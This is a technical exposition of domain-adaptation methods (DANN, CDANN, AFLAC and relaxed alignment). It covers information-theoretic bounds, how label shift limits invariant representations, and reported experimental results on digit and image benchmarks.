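The proof works for any difference in frequency, so shares of 50% and 49% rule out a useful Z just as shares of 90% and 10% do. But the size of the difference matters at a finite penalty weight λ. In the hospital example, the shadow lowers the source classification loss by 0.28 bits and reveals 0.024 bits about the hospital, so DANN with λ = 1 would keep it. In the two-digit example without backgrounds, a feature that identifies the digit lowers the source loss by 0.469 bits but reveals 0.531 bits about the domain, so at λ = 1 discarding the digit entirely gives a better value of DANN's objective than keeping it.

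### More than two classes

With more classes, pure label shift turns independence into a condition on a weighted sum:

Σ (π_S,k − π_T,k) P(Z|Y=k) = 0, over all classes k

where π_S,k and π_T,k are the frequencies of class k. Suppose the source has zeros, ones and twos in proportions of 50, 25 and 25, and the target has them in proportions of 25, 50 and 25. Twos drop out of the sum, so the encoder must make zeros and ones indistinguishable but can keep twos apart. In general, the classes that are more common in the source, mixed in proportion to their excess, must have the same distribution of Z as the classes that are more common in the target.

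Each additional domain adds at most one condition of this kind. With K classes, invariance forces Z to be useless only if at least K domains have linearly independent lists of class frequencies. The probabilities of each value of Z under the K classes then satisfy K − 1 independent conditions, which all hold only if the probabilities are equal. Ten digits require ten such domains, so with two domains and many classes, an invariant representation can still be quite informative.

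The error rates still have a floor, equal to the total variation distance between the two label distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in class frequency. If the source contains all ten digits equally often and the target contains only 0 to 4, the floor is 0.5. An encoder can reach it by merging each of the digits 0 to 4 with one of the digits 5 to 9.

### The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues

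Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound that also covers partly invariant representations. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two classes,

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T)]²

where Y_S and Y_T stand for the label distributions in the two domains, and Z_S and Z_T for the distributions of the representation. The bound applies when the labels are at least as far apart as the representations. The proof compares the true labels with the predictions Ŷ:

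1. The predictions depend only on Z, and processing Z cannot add information about the domain. Therefore d_JS(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) ≤ d_JS(Z_S, Z_T).
2. The Jensen–Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality, so d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ d_JS(Y_S, Ŷ_S) + d_JS(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) + d_JS(Ŷ_T, Y_T).
3. Within a domain, the divergence between labels and predictions is at most the difference between the share of positive labels and the share of positive predictions. That difference is at most the error rate ε, so d_JS(Y, Ŷ) ≤ √ε.
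4. Substituting steps 1 and 3 into step 2 gives d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ d_JS(Z_S, Z_T) + √ε_S + √ε_T.
5. Since √ε_S + √ε_T is at most √(2(ε_S + ε_T)), moving d_JS(Z_S, Z_T) to the left and squaring both sides gives the bound.

In the two-digit example the divergence between the label distributions is 0.531 bits. With an invariant Z the bound is half of that, about 0.27. This is valid but loose, because the errors in fact sum to at least 0.8, and to 1 under pure label shift. Most of the slack comes from step 3, since the divergence between two label distributions is often much smaller than the difference in their shares. Using total variation distance (TV) throughout avoids the square roots:

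ε_S + ε_T ≥ TV(Y_S, Y_T) − TV(Z_S, Z_T)

This version holds for any number of classes and gives exactly 0.8 in the example.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be the tightest. It is zero whenever the class frequencies match, even in their two-interval example, where the errors sum to 1 for a different reason. They also show that separate encoders for the source and target do not help, because the proof uses only the distributions of Z, not how the encoders produce them. Acuna and colleagues' adversarial method improved considerably on DANN, but they accept that the label distributions must be close and treat label shift as outside their scope.

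### Accuracy that peaks early

The theory predicts that target accuracy can fall as training makes the features more invariant. To check this, Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four source-target pairs from MNIST, SVHN and USPS, a set of handwritten digits from US mail. Digit frequencies differ across the three sets. All images were 16-by-16-pixel grayscale, and every run used the same small network with two convolutional layers.

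In all four runs, target accuracy rose rapidly for fewer than ten iterations and then declined gradually. Accuracy on the source training images kept rising, so a developer without target labels would have seen no sign of the decline.

Zhao and colleagues enlarged the difference in frequencies in two further experiments. In one, they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapted to the full USPS set. In the other, they kept only zeros and ones in both sets and removed 70% of the MNIST zeros. The decline was steeper in both experiments and much larger than the variation across five random seeds.

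These results fit the theory, but the original four runs don't isolate label shift. The datasets also differ in handwriting and image style, and a network that overfits its source can lose target accuracy for reasons unrelated to class frequencies. The steeper decline in the unbalanced runs is better evidence because the researchers changed the class frequencies in those runs.

The bound explains little of this decline. If zeros and ones were equally common before the removal, zeros would make up 23% of the MNIST images afterwards, compared with 50% in USPS. Zhao's bound would then require the two error rates to sum to at least 0.03, while the total variation version would require at least 0.27.

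Li and colleagues varied the frequencies more systematically. Their source contained MNIST images of the similar-looking digits 4 and 9, with 20% fours, while the share of fours in the MNIST-M target ranged from 10% to 90%. DANN did well when this share was close to 20%, but poorly when fours became much more common. The comparison favored DANN, because they chose the discriminator's strength to maximize DANN's measured performance, which requires target labels. DANN's performance collapsed when the discriminator was too strong.

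They also gave MNIST, MNIST-M, USPS and SVHN different random digit frequencies, then used each in turn as the target and the other three as sources. DANN's accuracy averaged 71.5% over the four targets, barely above the 70.6% of a network without adaptation. Adversarial discriminative domain adaptation, which gives the encoder its own loss, averaged 62.4% and did worse than no adaptation on every target. A version of DANN that reweights the source classes to match estimated target frequencies, and gives more weight to the source sets most similar to the target, averaged about 77%.

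### Did the features lose the digit?

Target accuracy can fall because the encoder discarded the information about which digit is shown, or because it kept that information in a form that leads the source-trained classifier to the wrong label. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) separated these explanations by fitting a second classifier.

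Their source was the full MNIST set. The target was also MNIST, but with more and more digit classes removed. Every kind of target image therefore also occurred in the source, so ordinary training on the source should do well. A second series used MNIST-M as the target, with the same classes removed. In both series they varied the penalty from zero, which is ordinary training, to a setting equivalent to λ = 1.5.

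On MNIST, DANN's target error rose steadily as the source and target class frequencies diverged. On MNIST-M, DANN did better than training on the source alone when the frequencies differed slightly, but this advantage gradually disappeared as the difference grew.

Johansson and colleagues then froze each DANN encoder and trained a new classifier on its features using target labels. The new classifier did almost as well as a network trained entirely on labelled target images. So the features kept nearly all the information needed to distinguish the target digits, and most of DANN's error came from the mismatch between the features and the source-trained classifier.

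This does not contradict the limit on I(Z;Y), which applies to the two domains together. In the two-digit example, the three-valued code would also pass the test perfectly. Even under pure label shift, the target digits can remain distinct if the encoder spreads the digits missing from the target over them, but source accuracy then falls. The test therefore shows that the target digits were recoverable, but not how close the features came to independence. In a plot of the features, the classes were less separated when MNIST-M lacked zeros, ones and twos than when it included all ten digits.

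### Covering the target instead of matching it

The experiments with missing digits illustrate a more general argument by Johansson and colleagues. A classifier can learn the target from the source, however different the frequencies are, as long as the source's support (the set of inputs that can occur there) covers the target's. A penalty on the distance between the distributions also penalizes harmless differences in frequency.

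They replace the distance term with one that measures missing coverage. Leaving out sampling error, and assuming that P(Y|X) is the same in both domains, their bound on the target error has three parts:

ε_T ≤ (reweighted source error) + (coverage gap) + η

The first part weights each source error by P_T(Z)/P_S(Z) where the source density is above a chosen threshold, and by 1 elsewhere. The coverage gap is how much the target probability exceeds the source probability where the source density is below the threshold and the target density is higher. The last part, η, is the extra target error caused by differences in P(Y|Z) between the domains. P(Y|Z) can differ even when P(Y|X) is the same in both domains, as with the swap of sevens and ones. An invertible encoder, which never merges different inputs, has η = 0, but it cannot improve the coverage.

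In the two-digit example, if Z identifies the digit, all three parts are zero and the bound correctly gives a target error of zero. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues gives 0.8 for the same Z because the two distributions of Z are far apart. For the three-valued code, the source error and the distance are both zero, but η is 0.8. Nobody can measure η without target labels, so the order appears reversed to a developer.

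Wu and colleagues turn a similar idea into a training method, which they call asymmetrically relaxed alignment. In place of equality, the relaxed condition only limits how far the target density may exceed the source density:

P_T(Z) ≤ (1 + β) P_S(Z), for every value of Z

Setting β = 0 requires exact matching again, because one distribution cannot lie below the other everywhere. When β is above zero, the source may have regions with few or no target examples. The condition allows a classifier that is perfect on both domains if 1 + β is at least the larger of π_T/π_S and (1 − π_T)/(1 − π_S). A balanced source and a target with 90% positives need β to be at least 0.8, while the two-digit example needs at least 8.

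One way to train for the relaxed condition is to cap the discriminator's output. An optimal discriminator gives the source a probability of P_S/(P_S + P_T), which is at least 1/(2 + β) wherever the condition holds. Capping this probability at 1/(2 + β) makes the output constant there, so the encoder receives no gradient from the domain loss at those points. Another way is to rank the source images in each batch by the probability the discriminator gives them of being target images, and use only the top 1/(1 + β) of them in the domain loss. Wu and colleagues say the ranking has no strict justification on small batches, although it worked well in their experiments.

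On artificial data with a balanced source and 90% positives in the target, ordinary training reached 89.4% accuracy on the target and DANN reached 59.1%. A model with exact invariance and no source error could reach at most 60%. The ranking method reached 99.9%, even with β = 0.5, which is below the required 0.8. Some of the other relaxed methods varied widely between runs at that setting.

Wu and colleagues also tested on MNIST and USPS, with a balanced source and a target containing either all the digits or half of them. The table gives target accuracy in percent, and its two relaxed columns use the ranking method.

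| Source → target | Target digits | Source only | DANN | Relaxed, β = 1 | Relaxed, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 0–9 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| MNIST → USPS | 0–4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| MNIST → USPS | 5–9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 49.1 | 60.8 |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–9 | 49.4 | 81.9 | 78.8 | 75.6 |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4 | 57.6 | 68.2 | 83.5 |
| USPS → MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3 | 37.1 | 45.4 | 41.1 |

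DANN raised accuracy by 12 points in one direction and 32 in the other when the target contained all ten digits. When half the digits were missing from the target, it lowered accuracy by 12 to 31 points in three of the four cases. The exception was the hardest case, where source-only accuracy was 30.3%. A model with exact invariance and no source error could reach at most 50% target accuracy in any of the four cases. DANN reached 57.6% in one of them, so it must have made errors on the source or fallen short of exact invariance there.

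At β = 1, the ranking method beat source-only training in only one of the four shifted cases, even though β = 1 should be enough when each remaining digit is twice as common in the target as in the source, as it is here. At β = 4 it did better in all four, though by barely a point in one. The required β depends on the target frequencies, which the developer doesn't know, and a larger β has its own drawbacks.

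One drawback of the relaxed condition is its weaker guarantee. Even if P(Y|Z) is the same in both domains, the condition ensures only that the target error is at most 1 + β times the source error. With β = 8, a source error of 1% allows a target error of up to 9%.

The relaxed condition also permits more wrong mappings. With a balanced two-class source and β = 1, an encoder could send every target image to the region of a single class, because that region holds half the source and the target may have twice the density there. To exclude such mappings, Wu and colleagues must assume that a chain of small steps through target images of the same class connects almost every target image to one that resembles the source. If the encoder changes smoothly and the source classes lie far apart in Z, such a chain cannot cross from one class to another. In their example, the source contains small and medium-sized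 cats and dogs, the target contains medium-sized and large ones, and the medium-sized animals link the two domains. They concede that the assumption may fail when the domains are completely disjoint, as MNIST and the color images of MNIST-M are.

Relaxing the constraint can also lower accuracy when class frequencies match. From USPS to MNIST with all ten digits, every relaxed variant of DANN that Wu and colleagues tested did worse than DANN. The capped discriminator with β = 4 reached 58.5%, compared with 81.9% for DANN.

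## How CDANN works: digit sets in which class and domain are related

DANN compares all MNIST images with all MNIST-M images, so a difference in class frequency counts as a difference between domains. The conditional version compares zeros only with zeros and ones only with ones. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, introduced it for domain generalization, where every training domain has labels. (They are not the group that devised the two-digit example.)

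Li and colleagues match P(Z|Y) across domains, instead of P(Z), for a causal reason. Matching P(Z) makes sense if P(Y|X) stays fixed, which is plausible when the input causes the label. In object recognition the class causes the image, and a new camera or viewing angle changes P(X|Y), what each class looks like. By Bayes' rule, this nearly always changes P(Y|X) as well.

### One discriminator for each class

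The encoder and classifier are the same as in DANN. With K classes and C domains, the method adds K discriminators, one for each class. Discriminator j receives only images of class j and outputs a probability for each domain. Its loss is

L_j = −Σ (average of log q_j(m|Z) over the images of class j in domain m), over m = 1, …, C

where q_j(m|Z) is the probability it gives to domain m. Because the loss averages within each domain before adding, a domain with few zeros counts as much as one with many.

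One further discriminator receives images of all classes, with weights that make the class frequencies equal. An image of class y from domain m gets the weight

β_m(y) = 1 / (K · P_m(Y=y))

where P_m(Y=y) is the share of class y in that domain. In the MNIST set with 90% zeros and 10% ones, each zero gets a weight of 0.56 and each one a weight of 5, so each digit makes up half of the total. The digit alone then gives no clue to the domain.

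With L_norm as the loss of this reweighted discriminator, the objective is

V = L_y − λ (Σ L_j + L_norm)

The encoder and classifier minimize V while all the discriminators maximize it, again through gradient reversal. Ten digits require eleven discriminators.

If Z has the same distribution across domains within every class, the reweighted mixtures also match, since they combine the same distributions in equal proportions. The reverse can fail, because an encoder that swaps sevens and ones in one domain leaves the mixture unchanged. However, the classification loss now covers every domain and penalizes that swap. If Z identifies the class in every domain, sevens occupy a region of Z that contains no other digit, so matching the mixtures there also matches the sevens. With perfect classification, the reweighted discriminator alone enforces the same constraint as the class discriminators.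 Li and colleagues added the reweighted discriminator because a discriminator trained on a class with few images can easily overfit.

### What the encoder minimizes

A simpler form of CDANN uses one discriminator that receives both Z and the true class Y. The derivation of the lowest loss for DANN's discriminator carries over, with every probability now also conditioned on y, and gives

min L_d = H(E|Z,Y) = H(E|Y) − I(E;Z|Y)

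H(E|Y) depends only on how the training data combine classes and domains, so with an optimal discriminator, the encoder and classifier minimize L_y + λ I(E;Z|Y), up to a constant. As λ grows, this objective rules out representations that carry information about the domain within any class, a constraint called separation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) likewise defines CDANN as matching the distribution of features across domains for every label.

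With one discriminator per class, the lowest value of L_j is C(log₂ C − JS_j), where JS_j is the Jensen–Shannon divergence extended to the C distributions of Z for class j. Adding these terms gives rare and common digits equal weight, whereas I(E;Z|Y) weights each class by its frequency. Both penalties are zero for the same representations, provided every class occurs in every domain.

Separation also removes the limit that independence puts on label information. DANN pushes I(Z;E) to zero, which leaves at most H(Y|E) bits about the class, and each bit that Z carries about the domain raises this limit by one bit. CDANN instead pushes I(Z;E|Y) to zero and leaves I(Z;E) free. Under separation, Z can reveal the domain only through the class, so I(Z;E) is at most I(Y;E). The limit on I(Z;Y) becomes

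H(Y|E) + I(Y;E) = H(Y)

which is no restriction at all. Setting Z = Y reaches it. Once the class is known, a representation that consists of the class adds nothing about the domain, so I(E;Z|Y) is exactly zero. CDANN therefore permits a perfect classifier however much the class frequencies differ, as long as the image determines the class.

In the example where 90% of MNIST digits are zeros and 90% of MNIST-M digits are ones, CDANN reverses DANN's preference. CDANN needs labels in both domains, so both are now training domains. The table gives the information in bits for the digit itself, the three-valued code that satisfied independence, and a constant.

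| Z | About the digit | About the domain (DANN's penalty) | About the domain within each class (CDANN's penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit | 1 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Three-valued code | 0.2 | 0 | 0.269 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given that an image shows a zero, the discriminator can predict MNIST with 90% confidence, which gives a loss of 0.469 bits. If Z is the digit, the discriminator can do no better, so CDANN does not push the encoder to change Z. In the three-valued code, MNIST-M images of a one take the values a and b, while MNIST images of a one take only a. An image of a one with the value b must come from MNIST-M, and CDANN penalizes the code for making the domain identifiable.

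A constant Z also satisfies separation, so only the classification loss favors encoding the digit. In CDANN, that loss no longer conflicts with the adversarial term, so encoding the digit gives a better objective than a constant Z at any λ. Without the photographic backgrounds, DANN's objective at λ = 1 was better when the encoder discarded the digit.

### The decision threshold still moves

Separation makes the distribution of Z within each class the same in every domain. Write these distributions as p₁(z) for ones and p₀(z) for zeros, and let π_e be the share of ones in domain e. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an image is a one:

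P(Y=1|z,e) / P(Y=0|z,e) = [π_e / (1 − π_e)] · [p₁(z) / p₀(z)]

The second factor, p₁(z)/p₀(z), is the same in every domain, but the first depends on the domain through π_e. The best classifier therefore predicts "one" when p₁(z)/p₀(z) exceeds (1 − π_e)/π_e, which is 9 in the MNIST set, where ones are rare, and 1/9 in the MNIST-M set.

If Z identifies every digit, the ratio is either zero or infinite and the threshold doesn't matter. Suppose instead that the images are so blurred that the best Z is a guess that is right 80% of the time for both digits. The ratio is then 4 when the guess is "one" and 1/4 when it is "zero". Neither value is extreme enough to change the prediction in either domain, so the best classifier calls every MNIST image a zero and every MNIST-M image a one, with an error of 10% in each domain. A single classifier trained on both domains follows the guess and is wrong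 20% of the time in each.

One classifier on Z can give the right probabilities in every domain only if Z satisfies sufficiency, meaning that the domain adds no information about the label once Z is known. Federici and colleagues write the corresponding penalty as I(Y;E|Z), which is CDANN's penalty with Y and Z swapped. According to the odds formula, separation also gives sufficiency in a two-class problem when either the class frequencies match across domains or Z determines the class.

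Li and colleagues balance the classes during training, so their guarantee that the joint distribution of Z and Y matches applies only to a target whose classes are also balanced. For other targets, they expect reliable results if features and labels are strongly correlated, as when the ratio is close to zero or infinite. According to *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations* (Li, 2018), an earlier method similarly guarantees a matching joint distribution only if P(Y) is the same in the training and test domains.

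Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) generalize the problem in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*. They divide the factors that produce an image into core factors, which people use to assign the label, and others such as style and background. CDANN's advantage over DANN is that it allows the frequency of the core factors to differ between domains. But if the probability of the label given the core factors also differs, a classifier that is optimal for the source cannot be optimal for the target.

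If CDANN makes P(Z|Y) the same across domains, Lemberger and Panico's correction for label shift gives the right threshold, but it requires the class frequencies in the target domain or an estimate of them.

### What conditioning on the class costs

CDANN needs labels from every domain it compares. In unsupervised adaptation the target has none, so developers cannot apply CDANN to it directly. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) conditions on the classifier's predictions instead. In domain generalization, CDANN matches only the training domains. Examples of a class may still look different in the target domain, and there is no target data to check this with.

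Dividing the data by class also leaves each discriminator with fewer examples. A large network can memorize a few dozen images, and the encoder then receives gradients that reflect the peculiarities of those images. The reweighted discriminator has a similar problem, because a few rare images can dominate its loss. If a class occurs in only one domain, there are no images of that class from another domain to compare.

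Large numbers of domains also cause trouble. Zhu (2022) found that DANN and CDANN collapse the feature space, but less so on iWildCam, a set of wildlife pictures with 323 domains. Zhu's explanation is that a discriminator with so many domains is hard to train, so it has little influence on the encoder.

Separation can also remove useful features. In the earlier conditional-shift example, where Hospital B has a worse scanner, the shadow still helps with diagnosis at both hospitals, and a classifier that uses it has an average error of 30%. DANN does not penalize use of the shadow, because shadows are equally common at both hospitals, but CDANN does, because the shadow carries 0.035 bits of information about the hospital once the label is known.

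If the shadow is the only input, strict separation forces the encoder to discard it, and the error rises to 50%. At a finite penalty weight λ, keeping the shadow lowers the classification loss over the two hospitals together by 0.119 bits but adds to the penalty. The encoder keeps the shadow at λ = 1, but its total loss is lower without it once λ exceeds about 3.4. The same penalty applies to a feature that causes the label, such as a risk factor that is more common in one domain.

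### The experiments of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST digits rotated by 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, with each angle as a domain. They trained on three angles and tested on the fourth. To vary the class frequencies, they drew between 80 and 160 training images at random for each digit at each angle. Each digit's discriminator therefore trained on at most 480 images, although it had two hidden layers of 1,024 units.

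They also used two collections with more realistic images. VLCS combines four existing photo datasets that share five classes, such as birds and cars. PACS contains photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. They started from a pretrained AlexNet for both.

The table shows average accuracy in percent over the four targets in each collection. Li and colleagues tested the class discriminators and the reweighted discriminator separately and together.

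| Images | Ordinary training | DANN | Class discriminators only | Reweighted discriminator only | Both (CDANN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 85.7 | 87.4 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| VLCS | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.9 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| PACS | 65.3 | 67.6 | 69.3 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

CDANN beat DANN on eleven of the twelve targets. The exception was photos in PACS, where CDANN reached 78.7% and DANN reached 80.4%. CDANN's average lead was only 0.9 to 1.4 points, and Li and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

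The results for each type of discriminator alone are less consistent. On the rotated digits, the class discriminators alone did worse than DANN for three of the four angles. When the target was 90 degrees, they reached 80.1%, compared with 83.0% for DANN and 84.0% for the reweighted discriminator. The small number of images for each digit could explain the lower accuracy, and the reweighted discriminator was meant to solve that problem.

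On PACS the order was reversed, and the class discriminators did slightly better alone than in combination. Li and colleagues attribute the reweighted discriminator's weak result to larger differences between the domains and between their class frequencies. This is a little puzzling, because the weights are meant to correct for class frequencies.

The rotated digits are also a weak test of the theory. With 80 to 160 images per digit and angle, knowing the class gives only about 0.02 bits of information about the domain, so making features independent of the domain conflicts very little with classification. Some of the difficulty came from the small training sets and the 30-degree gaps between angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used all of MNIST and angles 15 degrees apart, and ordinary training reached 95.6% on unrotated digits, compared with 75.4% in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

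### How invariant the features can be without losing accuracy

Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019), in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, disagree with Li and colleagues about the source of the difficulty. They accept that the class often causes the image, but point out that invariance and accuracy do not conflict for this reason as long as class and domain are independent.

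Class and domain are often related in practice. The WISDM dataset, for example, contains motion-sensor readings from 36 people, each treated as a domain, for six activities such as walking and jogging. The activities recorded vary from person to person because some unathletic participants avoided jogging and climbing stairs, and the organizers added some activities too late for the first participants.

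Akuzawa and colleagues asked how much domain information an encoder can remove without losing accuracy. For any representation,

H(E|Z) ≤ H(E,Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) + H(E|Z,Y) ≤ H(Y|Z) + H(E|Y)

If the image determines the class, a perfect classifier needs H(Y|Z) = 0. The uncertainty about the domain can then be at most H(E|Y). Subtracting from H(E) turns this into a minimum on the information that Z must carry about the domain:

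I(E;Z) ≥ I(E;Y)

Z must contain at least as much information about the domain as the class Y does. Setting Z = Y achieves this minimum, which is 0.531 bits in the two-digit example.

Akuzawa and colleagues also allow for labels that the image does not fully determine. They prove that full invariance and the best possible accuracy conflict whenever I(E;Y) is greater than H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains given the image. They describe the conflict as occurring under this condition, but it can also occur when the condition is not met. In the label-shift example with two hospitals, I(E;Y) is 0.07 bits and H(Y|X) is about 0.68 bits, yet making Z independent of E still makes it useless for diagnosis.

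Their method, adversarial feature learning with accuracy constraint (AFLAC), uses one discriminator that receives only Z and learns to predict the domain as usual. The encoder and classifier then minimize

L_y + λ · KL(P(E|Y) ‖ q(E|Z))

averaged over the training images. P(E|Y), the share of each class that comes from each domain, can be counted from the training labels. The encoder tries to make the discriminator's output match these shares, rather than a uniform guess.

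When Z is the digit in the two-digit example, the best discriminator gives MNIST a probability of 90% for zeros and 10% for ones. These match the true shares, so AFLAC's penalty is zero. A penalty that pulls the output towards 50% for every image would be 0.74 bits for the same Z. AFLAC also penalizes discarding the digit. If Z is constant, the discriminator outputs 50% for every image and AFLAC's penalty is 0.53 bits, whereas CDANN's is zero.

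If Z identifies the class, the AFLAC and CDANN penalties are zero under the same condition. Z then determines Y, so P(E|Z) equals P(E|Z,Y), and making it equal to P(E|Y) is separation. AFLAC does this with one discriminator, however many classes there are.

### Stronger links between digit and angle

Akuzawa and colleagues varied the link between class and domain by making three versions of MNIST, each with digits at six angles from 0 to 75 degrees. Digits 5 to 9 always had 100 images each per angle. Digits 0 to 4 also had 100 each at 0 degrees, but the number fell steadily to 50 at 75 degrees in the weak version and to 25 in the medium version. In the strong version, it alternated between 100 and 25 from one angle to the next. With the unrotated digits as the target, the mutual information between class and domain in the training data is 0.007 bits for the weak version, 0.026 for the medium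 and 0.073 for the strong.

Besides DANN and their own implementation of CDANN, they tested a control that aims for full independence. It is identical to AFLAC except that the encoder pushes the discriminator's output towards P(E), the overall share of each domain. The table gives F-measures, which combine precision and recall, for digits 0 to 4 with the unrotated images as the target.

| Link between digit and angle | Ordinary training | DANN | CDANN | Control | AFLAC |
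|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.007 bits) | 82.5 | 85.3 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 89.6 |
| Medium (0.026 bits) | 83.9 | 84.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 90.6 |
| Strong (0.073 bits) | 71.3 | 79.2 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 80.0 |

AFLAC had the highest score in every row, and its lead over the control grew from 1.0 to 3.2 to 3.5 points. This comparison is the cleanest because the two methods differ only in the encoder's target distribution. In the strong version, AFLAC gained only on the digits whose frequencies varied. On the other digits, 5 to 9, it was within 0.2 points of the control.

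The other columns fit the theory less well. When the link was strong, DANN beat ordinary training by 8 points, its largest gain, and also did better than CDANN, although in theory a strong link should hurt DANN most. Digits 0 to 4 had only 25 images each at three of the five training angles, which may have been too few for the class discriminators. Akuzawa and colleagues also describe CDANN as requiring one discriminator per domain, whereas Li and colleagues use one per class, so the implementation may differ from the original.

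Averaged over all six target angles and all ten digits, accuracy varied less between methods. In the strong version it was 90.6% for ordinary training, 91.7% for DANN, 91.4% for CDANN and 92.9% for AFLAC.

The results on real data were even closer. On WISDM, where the class carries 0.18 bits of information about the person, the four methods scored between 83.8% and 84.4%, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 points. On PACS, ordinary training reached 67.4%, DANN 67.2% and AFLAC 68.0%. In a test of recognizing emotions in ten actors' speech, DANN averaged 60.3%, compared with 62.4% for ordinary training and 64.0% for AFLAC. DANN's deficit relative to ordinary training came from a single actor, for whom it scored 47.2% and ordinary training scored 76.6%. Over the other nine actors, DANN averaged almost a point higher than ordinary training.

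AFLAC's advantage may matter most when the developer cannot tune the penalty weight on the target. With a well-chosen weight, DANN and the control sometimes did better than AFLAC. Akuzawa and colleagues suggest that sacrificing some source accuracy for more invariance, which AFLAC is designed to avoid, can help on the target. But the accuracy of DANN and the control fell quickly when the weight was wrong, and the gap between AFLAC and its control widened at weights of 10 and 100. In one experiment, validation on the training domains selected a weight that large, and the target accuracy of DANN and the control dropped sharply.

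## Two constructed examples of perfect invariance and failed prediction

AFLAC and CDANN address the conflict that occurs when class frequencies differ between domains. Even when the frequencies are equal, a classifier trained on invariant features can fail on the target. Zhao and colleagues constructed a problem in which the encoder's features contain no information about the domain and the classifier makes no errors on the source, yet it misclassifies every target example. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, constructed a similar problem for separation, the constraint behind CDANN.

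### Two intervals

In the example of Zhao and colleagues, the input is a single number x, and half the examples in each domain are positive.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of x | uniform on (−1, 0) | uniform on (1, 2) |
| Positive when | x > −1/2 | x < 3/2 |
| Encoder g | z = x + 1 | z = x − 1 |
| Distribution of z | uniform on (0, 1) | uniform on (0, 1) |
| Positive when | z > 1/2 | z < 1/2 |

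A classifier that predicts "positive" between −1/2 and 3/2 is right about every x in both domains. The encoder g slides the two intervals on top of each other, so z carries no information about the domain. But the positives now fill the upper half of the interval in the source and the lower half in the target. Whatever a classifier predicts at a given z, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Since every z is equally likely in both domains, every classifier h on g(X) has

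ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1

Training pushes the source error towards 0, and therefore the target error towards 1. Without adaptation, a threshold at −1/2 would classify every target example as positive and misclassify only half of them.

Because the classes are balanced, independence allows Z to carry up to H(Y|E) = 1 bit about the label. The loss comes from the term that the derivation of that limit dropped:

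I(Z;Y) = I(Z;Y|E) + I(Z;E) − I(Z;E|Y) = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0

Within each domain, z determines the label, but it gives no information about the label when the two domains are pooled. CDANN penalizes the subtracted term, which here has its largest possible value. A positive example at z = 0.8 must come from the source, and one at z = 0.2 from the target, so g violates separation.

A different encoder satisfies both constraints. It folds the line at x = 1/2, which gives z = x + 1 in the source and z = 2 − x in the target. The positives lie above z = 1/2 in both domains, so one threshold classifies everything correctly. DANN's objective takes the same value for this encoder as for g, because both remove all information about the domain and both allow a perfect source classifier.

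### How the encoder raises λ*

In the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, λ* is the lowest joint error of any single classifier, meaning the sum of its errors on the two domains. It is 0 on the raw inputs and 1 on g(X). If the set of classifiers includes the opposite of each one, λ* cannot exceed 1, because the joint errors of a classifier and its opposite sum to 2.

Johansson and colleagues show that an encoder can raise λ* but cannot lower it. An encoder followed by a classifier is itself a classifier on X, so fixing the encoder leaves fewer classifiers to choose from. The same restriction means that the divergence between the domains can only fall or stay the same.

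Zhao and colleagues proved an upper bound that replaces λ* with a quantity that is easier to interpret. Let f_S and f_T be the labelling functions, which give the correct label for each input in the source and target. Leaving out sampling error,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|}

The last term is the rate at which the two labelling functions disagree on source inputs or on target inputs, whichever is smaller. The proof is the same as for the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, except that a labelling function replaces the best joint classifier h*. Using f_S gives the version with target inputs, and using f_T gives the version with source inputs. For the proof to hold, d must account for the labelling functions as well as the classifiers.

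The labelling functions on g(X) disagree at every z, so the last term is 1. For a classifier with no source error, the bound is then 1, which equals the true target error. With the folding encoder, the last term and the whole bound are 0.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the last term vanishes under covariate shift, when one labelling function applies to both domains. Here, the classifier that predicts "positive" between −1/2 and 3/2 is correct on both intervals, but the encoder g creates disagreement by merging inputs with different labels, such as −0.3 and 1.7, which both become 0.7.

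### Why nobody can check this without target labels

Applying separation requires target labels, and a developer who had them could detect g's failure with the ordinary classification loss alone. *Co-regularized Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes the usual compromise of matching the overall feature distributions and hoping that the classes align as a result.

Conditioning on predicted classes, as Long and colleagues do, would not reveal the error either. The prediction is a function of Z, so if Z has the same distribution in both domains, so does the pair of Z and the prediction. Under g, the discriminator therefore cannot tell the domains apart, even though the classifier confidently mislabels every target example.

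No other method could do better with the same data. Suppose the target labels were reversed, so that x > 3/2 was positive. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data would be unchanged, but g would now be the right encoder and the fold would be wrong about every target example. Wu and colleagues make the general point that target accuracy cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions.

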